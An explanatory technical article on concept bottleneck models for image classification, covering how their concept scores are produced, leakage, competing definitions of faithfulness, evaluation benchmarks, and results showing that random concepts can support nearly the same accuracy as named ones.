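# Faithfulness of Concept Bottleneck Models and Editing of Their Concept Scores

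## What is a concept bottleneck model, and where do its scores come from?

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a classifier, usually of images, that first scores its input on each concept in a fixed list. The concepts are ones people can name, such as "curved beak" or "white belly". The model then computes the class, such as a species of bird, from those scores alone. This short layer of named scores is the bottleneck. An ordinary neural network instead uses thousands of internal numbers that have no names. A person can read a CBM's scores to see why it chose a species, or change a score that looks wrong and see whether the predicted species changes. Both uses assume that each score measures the concept it is named after and that the predicted class depends on it. A good deal of research has examined whether these assumptions hold.

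*CHOQOLATE* (2026), a paper on how to organise the concept layer, traces concept bottleneck models (CBMs) to attribute-based classifiers from 2009, which needed concept annotations for every training image. Ordinary networks soon became more accurate than those early models. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived the approach with modern networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models* and gave it its current name. Since then, vision-language models have removed the need for human concept labels. The best known is CLIP, which learned from captioned images to place a picture and a matching phrase close together in a shared space. According to *CHOQOLATE*, CLIP is now the most widely used backbone for CBMs.

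### From image to class

A pretrained network, the backbone f, turns an image x into a list of activations, a = f(x). The concept predictor π turns the activations into K concept scores, ĉ = π(a), one for each named concept. K is typically much smaller than the number of activations. The label predictor h turns the concept scores into class scores, h(π(f(x))), and the model predicts the class with the highest score. This notation follows *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026). Older papers often write f(g(x)), where g covers everything up to the concept scores and f is the label predictor.

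The label predictor is usually linear. Class k has a weight wₖⱼ for each concept j and a constant bₖ, and its score is bₖ + Σⱼ wₖⱼĉⱼ. Each product wₖⱼĉⱼ is the contribution of concept j to class k's score.

A toy model has three concepts, two species and constants of zero. For one photograph, its concept predictor gives scores of 0.2 for curved beak, 0.9 for red wing and 0.6 for white belly.

| Concept | Score | Weight for A | Contribution to A | Weight for B | Contribution to B |
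|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curved beak | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 | −1 | −0.2 |
| Red wing | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| White belly | 0.6 | −1 | −0.6 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Class score | | | 0.7 | | 2.2 |

The model predicts species B. The usual explanation for a user is the last column, sorted by size: white belly +1.5, red wing +0.9, curved beak −0.2. These numbers add up exactly to the class score, but they can mislead a hasty reader. Red wing has the highest score of the three concepts and looks like the second-best reason for B, but it also adds 0.9 to A, so it doesn't help decide between them. B leads A by 1.5 because the belly contributes 2.1 more to B than to A, and the beak contributes 0.6 less.

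### Training the two parts

Koh and colleagues use training images labeled with a class and the true value of every concept, and they compare three ways of training on them.

In independent training, the concept predictor learns to predict the true concept values from the image, while the label predictor separately learns to predict the class from the true values. The two parts meet only at test time, when the label predictor has to work with predicted values it never saw in training. In sequential training, the concept predictor learns first and the label predictor then learns from its outputs, mistakes included. Joint training fits both at once by minimising

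class loss + λ × (sum of the concept losses),

where λ sets how much the concepts matter relative to the class. As λ goes to zero the concepts drop out and an ordinary network remains; as λ grows very large, the result approaches the sequential model.

Much of this work tests models on CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species. On CUB, Koh and colleagues measured a class error of 24.0% for independent training, 24.3% for sequential and 19.9% for joint, compared with 17.5% for a standard network without concepts. Average error on the individual concepts was between 3.1% and 3.4% for all three. The second task was to grade arthritis from knee x-rays, using ten clinical findings such as bone spurs as the concepts. On that task, all three versions did about as well as the standard network or slightly better.

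Joint training regains accuracy on birds because the class loss can change the concept predictor. The scores may then drift towards whatever helps to identify the species, provided they still fit the concept labels tolerably well. This drift is one way leakage arises, where the scores carry information about the class beyond what the concept names express. Independent training prevents such drift because it trains the concept predictor without the class loss and the label predictor without predicted scores. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) point out in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* that most of the later designs that rely on vision-language models are sequential.

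### Where the scores come from

In the original design, the concept predictor learns from human labels that need some processing first. Crowdworkers, not bird experts, annotated each CUB photograph with 312 yes-or-no attributes, one worker per annotation, and they disagreed about, for example, whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crows in the data were labeled as having black wings, every crow got that label. They then kept only the 112 attributes that at least ten species shared. The resulting labels describe the species more than the individual photograph. A bird whose belly is hidden behind a branch is still labeled white-bellied in training if its species usually is, and males, females and juveniles of one species all share the same labels.

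For birds, the concept predictor in this design outputs a logit, an unbounded number z that the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts into a probability. A logit of 0 means 50%. The user normally reads the probability, but the label predictor in the sequential and joint models takes the logit. Giving it the probabilities instead raised the joint model's class error from 19.9% to 22.4%, perhaps because values squeezed between 0 and 1 make training harder. The x-ray scores instead estimate a radiologist's grade on a standardised scale.

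Few datasets come with labels like these. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, get around the problem by borrowing concepts from somewhere else. They freeze a trained backbone and, for a concept like "stripes", collect images with and without stripes from a separate annotated dataset; fifty pairs were enough in their experiments. They run these images through the backbone and fit a linear support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the flat boundary best separating the two groups of activations. The vector v at right angles to that boundary is the concept's direction, known as a concept activation vector. For a new image, the score is the projection of its activations onto the direction:

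ĉⱼ = ⟨f(x), vⱼ⟩ / ‖vⱼ‖².

This number measures how far the activations extend along the "stripes" direction. It is not a probability or a logit, and zero does not mark the boundary between striped and plain, because the formula leaves out the boundary's offset. A sparse linear label predictor, trained with a penalty that pushes many of its weights to zero, then learns to predict the classes from the projections.

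The loss in accuracy varied a lot with the available concepts. With eight dermatological concepts, the bottleneck model nearly matched the original network at telling malignant from benign skin lesions (0.947 against 0.963 for the area under the ROC curve, where 1 is perfect). On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred everyday categories, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 52.0% with 170 general visual concepts.

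When a concept has no labelled examples, Yuksekgonul and colleagues use CLIP's encoding of the phrase that names it as the concept's direction. The score is then the similarity between image and text, up to scaling. With 527 concepts from ConceptNet, a public graph of common-sense relations, this method raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 60.0%. The backbone has to be CLIP's image encoder, since the encodings of the phrase and the image must lie in the same space. CLIP is also less dependable on specialist terms, such as the "blue-whitish veil" of dermatology.

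Oikarinen, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, removed the first of these limits by using CLIP as a teacher. The term "post-hoc CBM" has since broadened to include their design and any other that adds a concept layer and a new label predictor to a frozen backbone.

1. GPT-3, a language model, lists the important features of each class, the things that commonly appear around it and the broader categories it belongs to. Filters then remove phrases longer than 30 characters, near-copies of class names, near-duplicates of one another and concepts that barely register with CLIP on the training images.
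2. CLIP computes the similarity of every training image to every remaining phrase, which gives each concept a column of numbers, one per image.
3. A linear layer on top of the frozen backbone learns to reproduce the pattern of each column. The training objective standardises both sides and cubes them before comparing, so that the images where a concept is strongest count most. Concepts that the layer cannot reproduce well enough on validation images drop out.
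4. A sparse linear label predictor learns the classes, with 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class.

The finished model runs without CLIP. It was the first CBM to work at the scale of ImageNet, where it used 4,505 concepts and reached 72.0% accuracy, compared with 76.1% for the standard network. Each concept score approximates a CLIP similarity, rescaled so that the training images average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A positive score for "white belly" therefore means that the image matches the concept better than the average training image does, according to the backbone's approximation of CLIP, but it doesn't establish that the belly is white.

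Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, argued that concept scores learned from CLIP often fail to match the image, and that concept lists written by language models include things that can't be seen, such as "loud music". They replaced CLIP similarity with Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts free-text descriptions. The detector takes each training image and the concepts that a language model proposed for its class, and returns boxes with confidence values. A concept is labelled 1 if at least one of its boxes exceeds a confidence threshold and 0 otherwise, and concepts that never get a box are dropped from the list. The concept predictor then learns to predict these yes-or-no labels, partly from crops of single boxes, which might show a beak without the rest of the bird. Its logits are standardised and passed to the label predictor. On CUB, the method reached 75.8% accuracy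 with only five concepts per class on average.

The detector checks an image only for the concepts that the language model proposed for its class. If the language model never proposed "white belly" for a species, an image of that species gets the label 0 for that concept, even when a white belly is in plain view. This affects how to interpret the scores, because the labels depend on both the detector's results and the language model's lists.

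Newer methods get scores from other sources. Schmalwasser and colleagues describe asking a generative vision-language model whether the concept is present and using the probability it assigns to "Yes" as the score, which has at least the form of a probability. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) finds the concepts first and names them afterwards, reversing the usual order. The concepts come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each CLIP embedding from a few entries in a learned dictionary. A multimodal language model then names each entry from the images where it is strongest, so the name is a guess. The score is the amount of that entry in the image.

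The same displayed score can therefore mean different things. In the toy example, 0.6 for white belly is a probability of 60%. If it were a raw logit, it would correspond to a probability of about 65%. In a label-free CBM, it would put the image 0.6 standard deviations above the training average, and if the concept is rare, the belly could easily not be white. If it were a projection onto a concept direction, it would mean little without other images' scores for comparison.

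### Paths around the scores

All of these designs work less well when the concept set is incomplete, meaning that even knowing every concept perfectly would not determine the class. A common remedy is to let the class predictor use information beyond the concepts.

*Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) introduces the concept embedding model (CEM), which computes two vectors from the image for each concept, one for "present" (c⁺) and one for "absent" (c⁻), together with a probability p. The user sees p, while the label predictor receives the mixture p·c⁺ + (1 − p)·c⁻. Since both vectors vary with the image, two photographs that both score 0.6 for "white belly" can send different inputs to the label predictor. Other models add an explicit, separate path from the image to the label. The hybrid model of Yuksekgonul and colleagues computes class scores as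 h(ĉ) + r(f(x)), where the residual r is a second linear predictor that takes the backbone activations f(x) as input and is trained only after the concept part is fixed. Adding r raised CIFAR-100 accuracy from 52.0% to 68.0%, close to the original model's 70.1%.

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, treat CEMs and residuals as types of sidechannel and measure how much a model relies on the sidechannel. They replace its content with something that does not depend on the image and count how often the prediction stays the same. Models trained for accuracy alone did poorly on this test. With a sidechannel, the contributions of the named concepts no longer add up to the class score, and in the extreme case the label predictor could ignore the concepts.

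### Inspection and correction

CBMs are attractive because their concepts serve as an explanation and because users can change those concepts to see what the model would then predict, according to *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026).

Papers differ in what they show people who inspect a model. Oikarinen and colleagues draw a bar for each of the largest contributions and write "NOT" before a concept whose score is negative. Their explanation for a red-headed woodpecker includes "a red head" and, further down, the absence of "a rosy breast". Bogani and colleagues showed study participants six boxes, blue for a detected concept and grey for an undetected one. With a cut-off of 0.5, the toy photograph would give two blue boxes and a grey one, which would not show that the red wing was irrelevant to the choice.

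A short list can also leave out too much. Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights for each class on CUB and checked how many predictions changed. For the label-free CBM, 49% did. For their own model, only 0.12% did, which is less impressive than it sounds because they had trained it to use about five concepts per class. When a model uses thirty concepts, a top-five list can omit weights that determine which class it predicts.

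Users can correct individual concepts in a CBM, which is hard to do with other methods. In an ordinary network, one can train a probe, a small classifier that tries to read a concept off the network's activations. Koh and colleagues did so on CUB and got 9.3% average concept error, against about 3% for the CBMs. They argue that even an accurate probe wouldn't let a user correct a concept, because nobody knows how to alter the activations so that only that concept changes. In a CBM, each concept has its own value. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the image can change that value, and the model recomputes the grade. In the toy example, someone who sees that the beak is plainly curved can raise its score of 0.2. She can work out from the weights that every 0.1 she adds will raise species A's score by 0.2 and lower species B's by 0.1.

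Koh and colleagues say that editing a concept score makes sense only to the extent that the predicted concepts match the true ones, which they propose to estimate from concept accuracy on held-out images. They acknowledge that if the held-out images share the training set's quirks, a model that has learned those quirks instead of the concepts will still pass this check.

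## What does it mean for a concept score to be faithful?

High concept accuracy means that a model's scores agree with the labels, but it doesn't show which part of the image produced a score or whether the class prediction depends on that score. Researchers have used "faithful" for all of these properties, and a model can have one without the others. Most uses have one of four meanings.

| Short name | What has to hold | Kind of test |
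|---|---|---|
| True of the image | The score matches the presence or degree of the concept in the photograph | Compare scores with reliable labels for individual images |
| Grounded | The score rests on the visible evidence that the concept names | Hide or alter that part of the image and measure the change in the score, or locate the pixels behind the score |
| True of the backbone | The score corresponds to something that the backbone has learned and that its original classifier uses | Try to rebuild the original classifier's outputs from the scores |
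| Confined to the scores | The class prediction depends on the displayed scores and nothing else | Predict the class from the displayed scores alone and compare the accuracy with the full model's |

### How the meanings come apart

In the earlier example, a branch hides the belly of a white-bellied bird. A concept predictor that recognises the species from its head can still give "white belly" a high score. That score is true of the bird, but it isn't grounded, since the belly isn't visible.

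The usual CUB labels reward this behaviour because they describe the species. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) compared these labels with the crowdworkers' original annotations of each photograph. The two agreed on about 82% of image–concept pairs, and on only 84% when the worker was most certain. A model that identified the species and looked up its concepts would therefore reach 100% concept accuracy without examining any attribute. A predictor that followed the evidence in each photograph would score around 82%, so the 95% that CBMs typically reach on CUB probably depends heavily on recognising the species. Some of the disagreement comes from annotation errors, though, such as workers marking body and tail concepts as present when only the head was in view.

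A score can also be wrong about the image but accurately reflect what the backbone computed. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compares images of the same class that do and don't show a concept. On CUB, the average CLIP similarity to the concept's name was almost identical for both groups, and CLIP rated the image without the concept higher in 40–50% of comparisons. CLIP seems to respond to the association between the concept and the class. If CLIP is also the backbone, a high "white belly" score for a bird with no white belly may accurately reflect the backbone's computation.

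Conversely, suppose a network distinguishes two species by wing colour alone, but its activations also contain enough information to recover the shape of the beak. A concept predictor trained on those activations may score the beak's shape correctly, from the beak's own pixels, even though the original classifier never used that shape.

In concept embedding models (CEMs), the label predictor receives vectors instead of the displayed probabilities, so its prediction can depend on information the scores don't show. Saralajew and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the species from a CEM's displayed probabilities. It reached 69.7% accuracy, compared with 76.9% for the CEM itself. When concepts were labelled for each photograph instead of each species, the gap widened to 15 points (52.2% against 67.5%). When the same kind of classifier received the vectors, it matched the CEM's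 accuracy or came within two points of it, so the missing information was in the vectors. A jointly trained CBM, which has no such vectors, still showed a gap of 3.6 points. Saralajew and colleagues think part of this gap may come from differences in how the two classifiers were trained. A gap that small doesn't support a strong conclusion.

Leakage can occur even when the label predictor uses only the scores. If a model gives "white belly" 0.61 for one species and 0.64 for another, the label predictor can learn to use the difference, although a reader would take both numbers to mean "probably white". A user who sees only blue boxes for detected concepts and grey boxes for undetected ones can't see the difference. When Saralajew and colleagues rounded the CBM's scores to yes or no, species-prediction accuracy fell by 5.1 points with photograph-level labels and by 0.6 with species-level labels.

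### Three definitions in use

Schmalwasser and colleagues define faithfulness as truth about the image. A concept predictor π with parameters θ is faithful if θ minimises

E₍ₓ,c₎ [ L(π(f(x)), c) ],

where c holds the true concept values for image x, L measures how far the scores are from them, and the average runs over the kind of images on which the model will be used. In the ideal case, each score equals the expected value of the concept given the image. The hidden belly therefore deserves a high score under this definition if birds that look like this one usually have white bellies, so the definition doesn't require grounding. It also leaves out the label predictor. That is deliberate, since Schmalwasser and colleagues show that even random projections can support accurate classification. One oddity is that "minimises" is a relative standard: the best predictor that a poor backbone allows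 would count as faithful and could still often be wrong.

*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand et al., 2026) instead defines faithfulness as "how accurately an explanation reflects the true reasoning process of the model". It requires a CBM to detect concepts accurately and each score to carry only its intended meaning. The accuracy condition doesn't follow from the definition. If a model mistakes a straight beak for a curved one and chooses the species on that basis, the explanation "curved beak" still accurately reflects its reasoning. In the paper's experiments on illustrated news articles, accuracy was also measured against similarities computed by CLIP and a text encoder, so a score counted as accurate if it was close to those models' outputs.

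For leakage, Moreau and colleagues use a measure called concept–task leakage, or CTL. For concept i it is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)).

Here, I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and H(y) is the uncertainty about the class before anything is known. CTL is positive when the predicted score carries more information about the class than the true concept does. A companion measure makes the same comparison for pairs of concepts, to detect scores that carry information about each other. In their jointly trained model, the poorly detected concepts leaked more than the others. This is some reason to pursue both conditions together, even though they are separate properties.

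Lai, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Vision-Language Interpretation via Concept Bottleneck Models*, equate a faithful concept with a stable one. They had noticed that label-free CBMs changed their explanations after slight disturbances of the image and of the wording of the concepts. In their example, a photograph of an operating room, even the predicted class changed. Their definition compares the scores ĉ of the original label-free CBM with the scores c̃ of a replacement. Vₖ is the share of the k highest-scoring concepts that two sets of scores have in common, and D is a distance between two sets of class probabilities. The replacement is faithful if, for every image:

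- Vₖ₁(c̃, ĉ) ≥ β₁, so its top concepts overlap with the original model's;
- Vₖ₂(c̃, c̃ + ρ) ≥ β₂ for every disturbance ρ up to size R₁, so its top concepts survive small changes;
- D(h(c̃), h(ĉ)) ≤ α₁, so its class predictions stay close to the original model's;
- D(h(c̃), h(c̃ + δ)) ≤ α₂ for every disturbance δ up to size R₂, so its class predictions survive small changes as well.

These conditions don't include the true concept values. If the original model reliably ranks "curved beak" at the top for a straight-beaked bird, a replacement that drops it is less faithful in this sense. Stability is still useful, because a reader can't learn much from an explanation that changes with invisible noise. But it is not one of the four meanings of faithfulness, and a model can be stable while failing on all four.

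Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, trace stability tests to the assumption that, on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. They consider this assumption more useful for disproving faithfulness than for proving it, since one counterexample is enough to disprove it, while a proof would have to cover nearly every input. They also expect every explanation to fail somewhere, because explanations are approximations that lose information. They would rather measure degrees of faithfulness than sort methods into faithful and unfaithful.

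A CBM still needs such a test, even though its explanation is part of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg call inherent interpretability "a claim until proven otherwise", and the CEM results support them. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, instead exempt inherently interpretable models and test other models by rebuilding the network's output from the explanation. But even a CBM with no hidden path only guarantees that its own label predictor used the scores. For a post-hoc CBM, this doesn't show that the original network worked that way.

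### What an edit makes true

These distinctions matter most when someone changes a score. In the toy model with species A and B, suppose the backbone mistakes a straight beak in a photograph for a curved one and gives "curved beak" a score of 0.9. With scores of 0.9 for "red wing" and 0.6 for "white belly", species A gets 2.1 and species B gets 1.5, so the model predicts A. A user sees the mistake and lowers the beak score to 0.1. Now A gets 0.5 and B gets 2.3, so the model predicts B.

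The new score describes the image correctly but not the backbone, which still has the activations of a curved beak and, with its original classifier, may well still predict A. If the bird is a B, the edit has also corrected the class prediction. If it is a juvenile A whose beak has yet to curve, a correct edit has made the class prediction wrong. A better class prediction, a more accurate description of the image and a more accurate account of the model are therefore different results, and evidence for one isn't evidence for the others. An engineer who wants to find out why the network confuses these species is better off keeping the original 0.9, because it reflects the backbone's activations.

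Koh and colleagues claim only that their interventions change the value of a predicted concept inside the model, not that they change the concept in reality. Feature attribution, which divides a prediction among the inputs, involves a similar choice. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the right method depends on the application, using credit scoring and biological discovery as examples. A rejected loan applicant needs to know what the scoring model used, while a biologist wants to learn about the genes themselves.

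Edits are harder to interpret when the score isn't grounded. Suppose the "curved beak" score follows cues to the species elsewhere in the picture. The label predictor, trained on such scores, uses them as evidence about the species. Saralajew and colleagues point out that when a person looks at the beak and corrects the score, the new value means something different from what the label predictor learned, and its effect on the class no longer reflects what the person saw.

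### CBM-Bench

Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, put several of these tests together. For CBMs trained with human concept labels, they measure five properties besides accuracy:

- Spatial grounding. One test, SUB, uses synthetic bird images in which one attribute replaces another, and checks whether the model reports the new attribute and drops the old one. Another, the energy pointing game (EPG), computes a heat map of the pixels that influenced a score and measures the share of the heat inside the annotated region.
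- Semantic coherence, the visual similarity of the regions that a concept's heat maps highlight in different images.
- Purity. For each true concept, this is the gap between the predicted concept that matches it best and the runner-up.
- Leakage, measured with CTL.
- Output completeness, which they measure by removing concepts in order of importance and tracking the fall in class accuracy. A steep fall, and so a small area under the curve, means that the prediction rests on a few concepts. They also run the test in reverse, restoring concepts one at a time.

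They compared six models with the same type of backbone. Three are "hard" models, whose label predictors receive yes-or-no values: AR-CBM, which predicts the concepts one after another, and two versions of SCBM, which models correlations between concepts. The other three are "soft" models: the ordinary CBM, the CEM, and MCBM, which uses noise and a penalty to limit the information each score can carry. The results on CUB, averaged over three training runs, were as follows.

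| Model | Class accuracy | Concept accuracy | Reports the added attribute | Still reports the removed attribute | EPG (Grad-CAM) | Deletion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR-CBM | 72% | 96% | 34% | 50% | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| SCBM-A | 73% | 96% | 34% | 48% | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| SCBM-G | 73% | 96% | 31% | 49% | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| CBM | 70% | 95% | 28% | 39% | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| CEM | 73% | 96% | 33% | 48% | 0.40 | 0.47 |
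| MCBM | 74% | 72% | 33% | 41% | 0.26 | 0.11 |

The SUB columns are the strongest evidence against faithfulness. On average, each of the six models reported the removed attribute more often than the one that replaced it, whereas a model that guessed without using the picture would report both equally often. We would expect this bias from models that recognise the species and fill in its usual attributes, and concept accuracies of 95% and 96% did not reveal it.

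The models rank differently on different metrics. MCBM has the highest class accuracy but by far the lowest concept accuracy. The ordinary CBM is the best at dropping the removed attribute and the worst at detecting the added one, which suggests that it simply predicts fewer attributes. The CEM has the best EPG score but the worst deletion area, because its evidence is spread over many concepts.

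EPG also depends on the method that draws the heat maps. On CUB, MCBM comes last with Grad-CAM but ties for first with Input×Gradient, another common method. The two methods' rankings of the six models have a correlation of −0.03 on CUB and −0.37 on Pascal-Part, a dataset of objects with labelled parts. Changing the method can also move a single model's score by more than the gap between the best and worst models. The ordinary CBM goes from 0.28 with Grad-CAM to 0.65 with Guided Grad-CAM. The masks that Alshami and colleagues list for CUB cover the whole bird, so heat on the tail apparently counts towards the score for a beak concept. These results can't show that one model is better grounded than another, but they can support the general finding that localisation is weak, especially on Pascal-Part, where Grad-CAM gives every model less than 0.08.

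Semantic coherence is even weaker evidence of faithfulness. The models score between 46% and 52% on CUB, but a model that always used the head to predict belly concepts could score well. Alshami and colleagues acknowledge that a heat map can be consistently wrong.

The hard models had the highest purity and almost no leakage. On CUB, their low leakage follows largely from using yes-or-no values. Each value holds at most one bit, and picking one of 200 species takes about 7.6. Because the species determines the species-level label, that label already carries as much information about the species as a yes-or-no value of the same frequency can, so CTL has little room to rise above zero. CTL also measures one concept at a time, and Saralajew and colleagues note that a full set of yes-or-no values can still identify the species.

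Leakage is easier to see on PartImageNet, which has only 40 concepts for 158 classes. A label predictor that received the true yes-or-no concepts reached about 12% accuracy. The hard models reached 9% to 10%, while the ordinary CBM reached 71%, the CEM 75% and a standard network 77%. All of the CBMs had concept accuracies of 98% or 99%. The ordinary CBM predicts labels only from its concept scores, so most of its 71% must come from information that the exact scores carry but the concept names don't express. The results also show a weakness of the deletion test. The hard models get excellent deletion areas, around 0.01, mainly because their accuracy is already low before any concepts are deleted.

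Alshami and colleagues also combine three of the measures into an "intervention risk", CTL + (1 − EPG) + (1 − purity), which they describe as a heuristic. By this measure the hard models are safer, though the soft ones are often more accurate. The formula involves no interventions, and its result depends on the heat-map method, because EPG does. They say that *CBM-Bench* doesn't provide a single ranking. It is also of little use for judging whether scores are true of the backbone, because none of the five measures compares a CBM with an original network.

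### CBX-Bench and plausible explanations

*CBX-Bench* (Karadag, Oklan et al., 2026) evaluates explanations as readers see them. Participants, mostly students, saw a photograph, its true class and the explanations of two CBMs. Each explanation showed the model's predicted class and up to five of the concepts that contributed most to that prediction. Participants chose the more useful explanation or called it a tie. Three people judged each of 900 comparisons, which covered birds, everyday objects and scenes, and all three agreed on only 31% of them.

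Karadag and colleagues then had five multimodal language models rate each explanation from 1 to 9 and added up the ratings. When people had a clear preference, the summed ratings matched it 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When people were unanimous, the ratings matched their preference 83.3% of the time. With ties included, agreement fell to 56.9%, compared with 34.9% by chance. The panel is therefore a usable but rough substitute for human raters.

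Ranking the models by explanation score gives a very different order from ranking them by accuracy. On CUB, CaBM, which classifies images from free-form captions, got the best explanation score (0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1) with 76.9% accuracy. V2C-CBM got the worst (0.31) with 83.0% accuracy.

The panel measures plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not the model's prediction was correct. The instructions for the language models in *CBX-Bench* include a criterion called "Concept Faithfulness", but it concerns whether the weights reflect "plausible discriminative importance". The raters see only the image, the classes and the short list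 of weighted concepts, not the rest of the scores, the backbone or any hidden path to the label.

Suppose two models list the same five concepts with the same weights for a photograph of a crow. One computed the class from those concepts, while the other recognised the crow directly and then listed the standard concepts for crows. The raters would give both the same rating. They could notice a concept that is plainly absent from the picture, so their ratings may contain some evidence about whether the scores are true of the image. Even this is uncertain, because the raters were instructed to judge whether concepts are relevant to the predicted class, and a crow's typical features are relevant to "crow" even when a branch hides them.

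Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve any human judgment, because people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation of it wouldn't need the explanation. They also argue that an explanation can help users without being faithful. In their hypothetical example, a system highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and would make better decisions, although the highlighted words had nothing to do with how the system reached its answer.

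Plausibility is still worth measuring, since an explanation that readers find irrelevant won't help them. Karadag and colleagues themselves warn against taking a high rank as proof that an explanation is fully faithful. It remains unknown whether plausible CBMs tend to be more faithful, and the two benchmarks can't settle this because no model appears in both.

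## Can a model classify well when its scores mean nothing?

Schmalwasser and colleagues built CBMs that used a random direction for each concept instead of a learned one. With enough of these random concepts, the models classified images almost as well as CBMs with real concepts. The researchers drew every weight of the concept predictor from a standard normal distribution, scaled each concept's weights to unit length, froze them, and trained only the label predictor. Each score was therefore an arbitrary mixture of the backbone's activations, and the name "white belly" would have fit any of them as well as "red wing".

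### Rebuilding the activations

The label predictor can succeed because random scores still allow it to work out what the activations were. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove this under three assumptions:

1. The activations lie in an m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional activation space, so a = Uz. The m columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors, and z is a list of m numbers.
2. The original classifier g is linear up to the softmax, the function that turns class scores into probabilities: g(a) = softmax(Wa).
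3. The concept scores are ĉ = σ(Pa). P is a random Gaussian matrix with K rows, one for each concept, K is at least m, and σ is a function that can be undone, such as tanh.

The derivation takes three lines:

σ⁻¹(ĉ) = Pa = (PU)z

z = (PU)⁺ σ⁻¹(ĉ)

h(ĉ) = softmax(W U (PU)⁺ σ⁻¹(ĉ)) = g(a)

The second line holds because the m columns of PU are linearly independent with probability 1, so the pseudoinverse (PU)⁺ recovers z exactly. In the experiments σ is the identity, so the last line reduces to one matrix multiplied by the scores. An ordinary linear label predictor can therefore reproduce the original classifier on every image.

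Suppose m = 2, and the two random scores are z₁ + 2z₂, labelled "curved beak", and 3z₁ − z₂, labelled "red wing". The original classifier scores species A as 2z₁ − z₂, which equals (5 × red wing − curved beak)/7. A CBM with weights of 5/7 on "red wing" and −1/7 on "curved beak" reproduces this score exactly, and its explanation is that red wings count strongly for the species and a curved beak slightly against it. Swapping the two labels would reverse the explanation without changing the predictions.

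Real activations probably don't lie in a flat subspace. Schmalwasser and colleagues also consider activations on a curved surface with m dimensions. A version of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a result about random projections, guarantees that enough random scores nearly preserve the distances between these activations. The number of scores needed grows in proportion to m but only with the logarithm of d. Recovering the activations from such scores may require a nonlinear label predictor, but most CBMs have a linear one.

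Srivastava and colleagues had already proved a related result that doesn't need the activations to be low-dimensional. Take any linear class score w·a + b. The best linear label predictor on K random scores approximates it with an expected squared error of at most

λₘₐₓ (1 − K/d) ‖w‖²,

where λₘₐₓ is the largest variance of the activations in any direction. The bound shrinks steadily as concepts are added, and the error is zero once K reaches d. The subspace argument improves on this because m may be far smaller than d, so a few hundred random scores could be enough for a backbone with thousands of activations.

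Schmalwasser and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-100 with a CLIP backbone. They increased the number of random scores and compared the results with those of CBMs with named concepts, including label-free CBMs and VLG-CBMs. The named concepts came from Broden (an annotated image collection), ConceptNet and GPT-3.5. As the number of random scores grew, accuracy rose towards that of a classifier with no bottleneck and, as the argument predicts, a linear decoder rebuilt the activations more precisely. The CBMs with named concepts did only marginally better than random ones of the same size. Results on CUB, CIFAR-10 and a synthetic dataset followed the same pattern.

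Models with arbitrary scores reach nearly the same class accuracy as models with named scores, so high accuracy is very weak evidence that the named scores are true of the image. These results don't show that the named scores were meaningless, or that their label predictors were rebuilding activations. The argument against relying on accuracy depends on training the label predictor on the scores it will receive. In independent training, the label predictor learns from true concept values and can't adapt to an arbitrary mixture, so good accuracy there is better evidence that the scores mean what their names suggest.

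### How leakage works

Random scores are an extreme case of leakage. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) use "concepts–task leakage" for the excess class information that CTL measures, and "interconcept leakage" for the excess information that scores carry about one another.

Their medical example shows how leakage can arise. A model recommends cancer treatment from biopsy images, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts cover. If the image contains a hint of spread, training can make the tumour grade score encode that hint too. A clinician reading the grade can't see the hint and may unknowingly erase it by correcting the grade.

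Leakage is possible because a concept score is usually a real number, which can carry much more information than a yes or no. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones, and the two concepts were "is a four" and "is a five". They removed every four and five from the data, so the true value of both concepts was always "no", and a classifier given only those values could do no better than guessing. Yet a label predictor given the predicted probabilities reached 69% accuracy.

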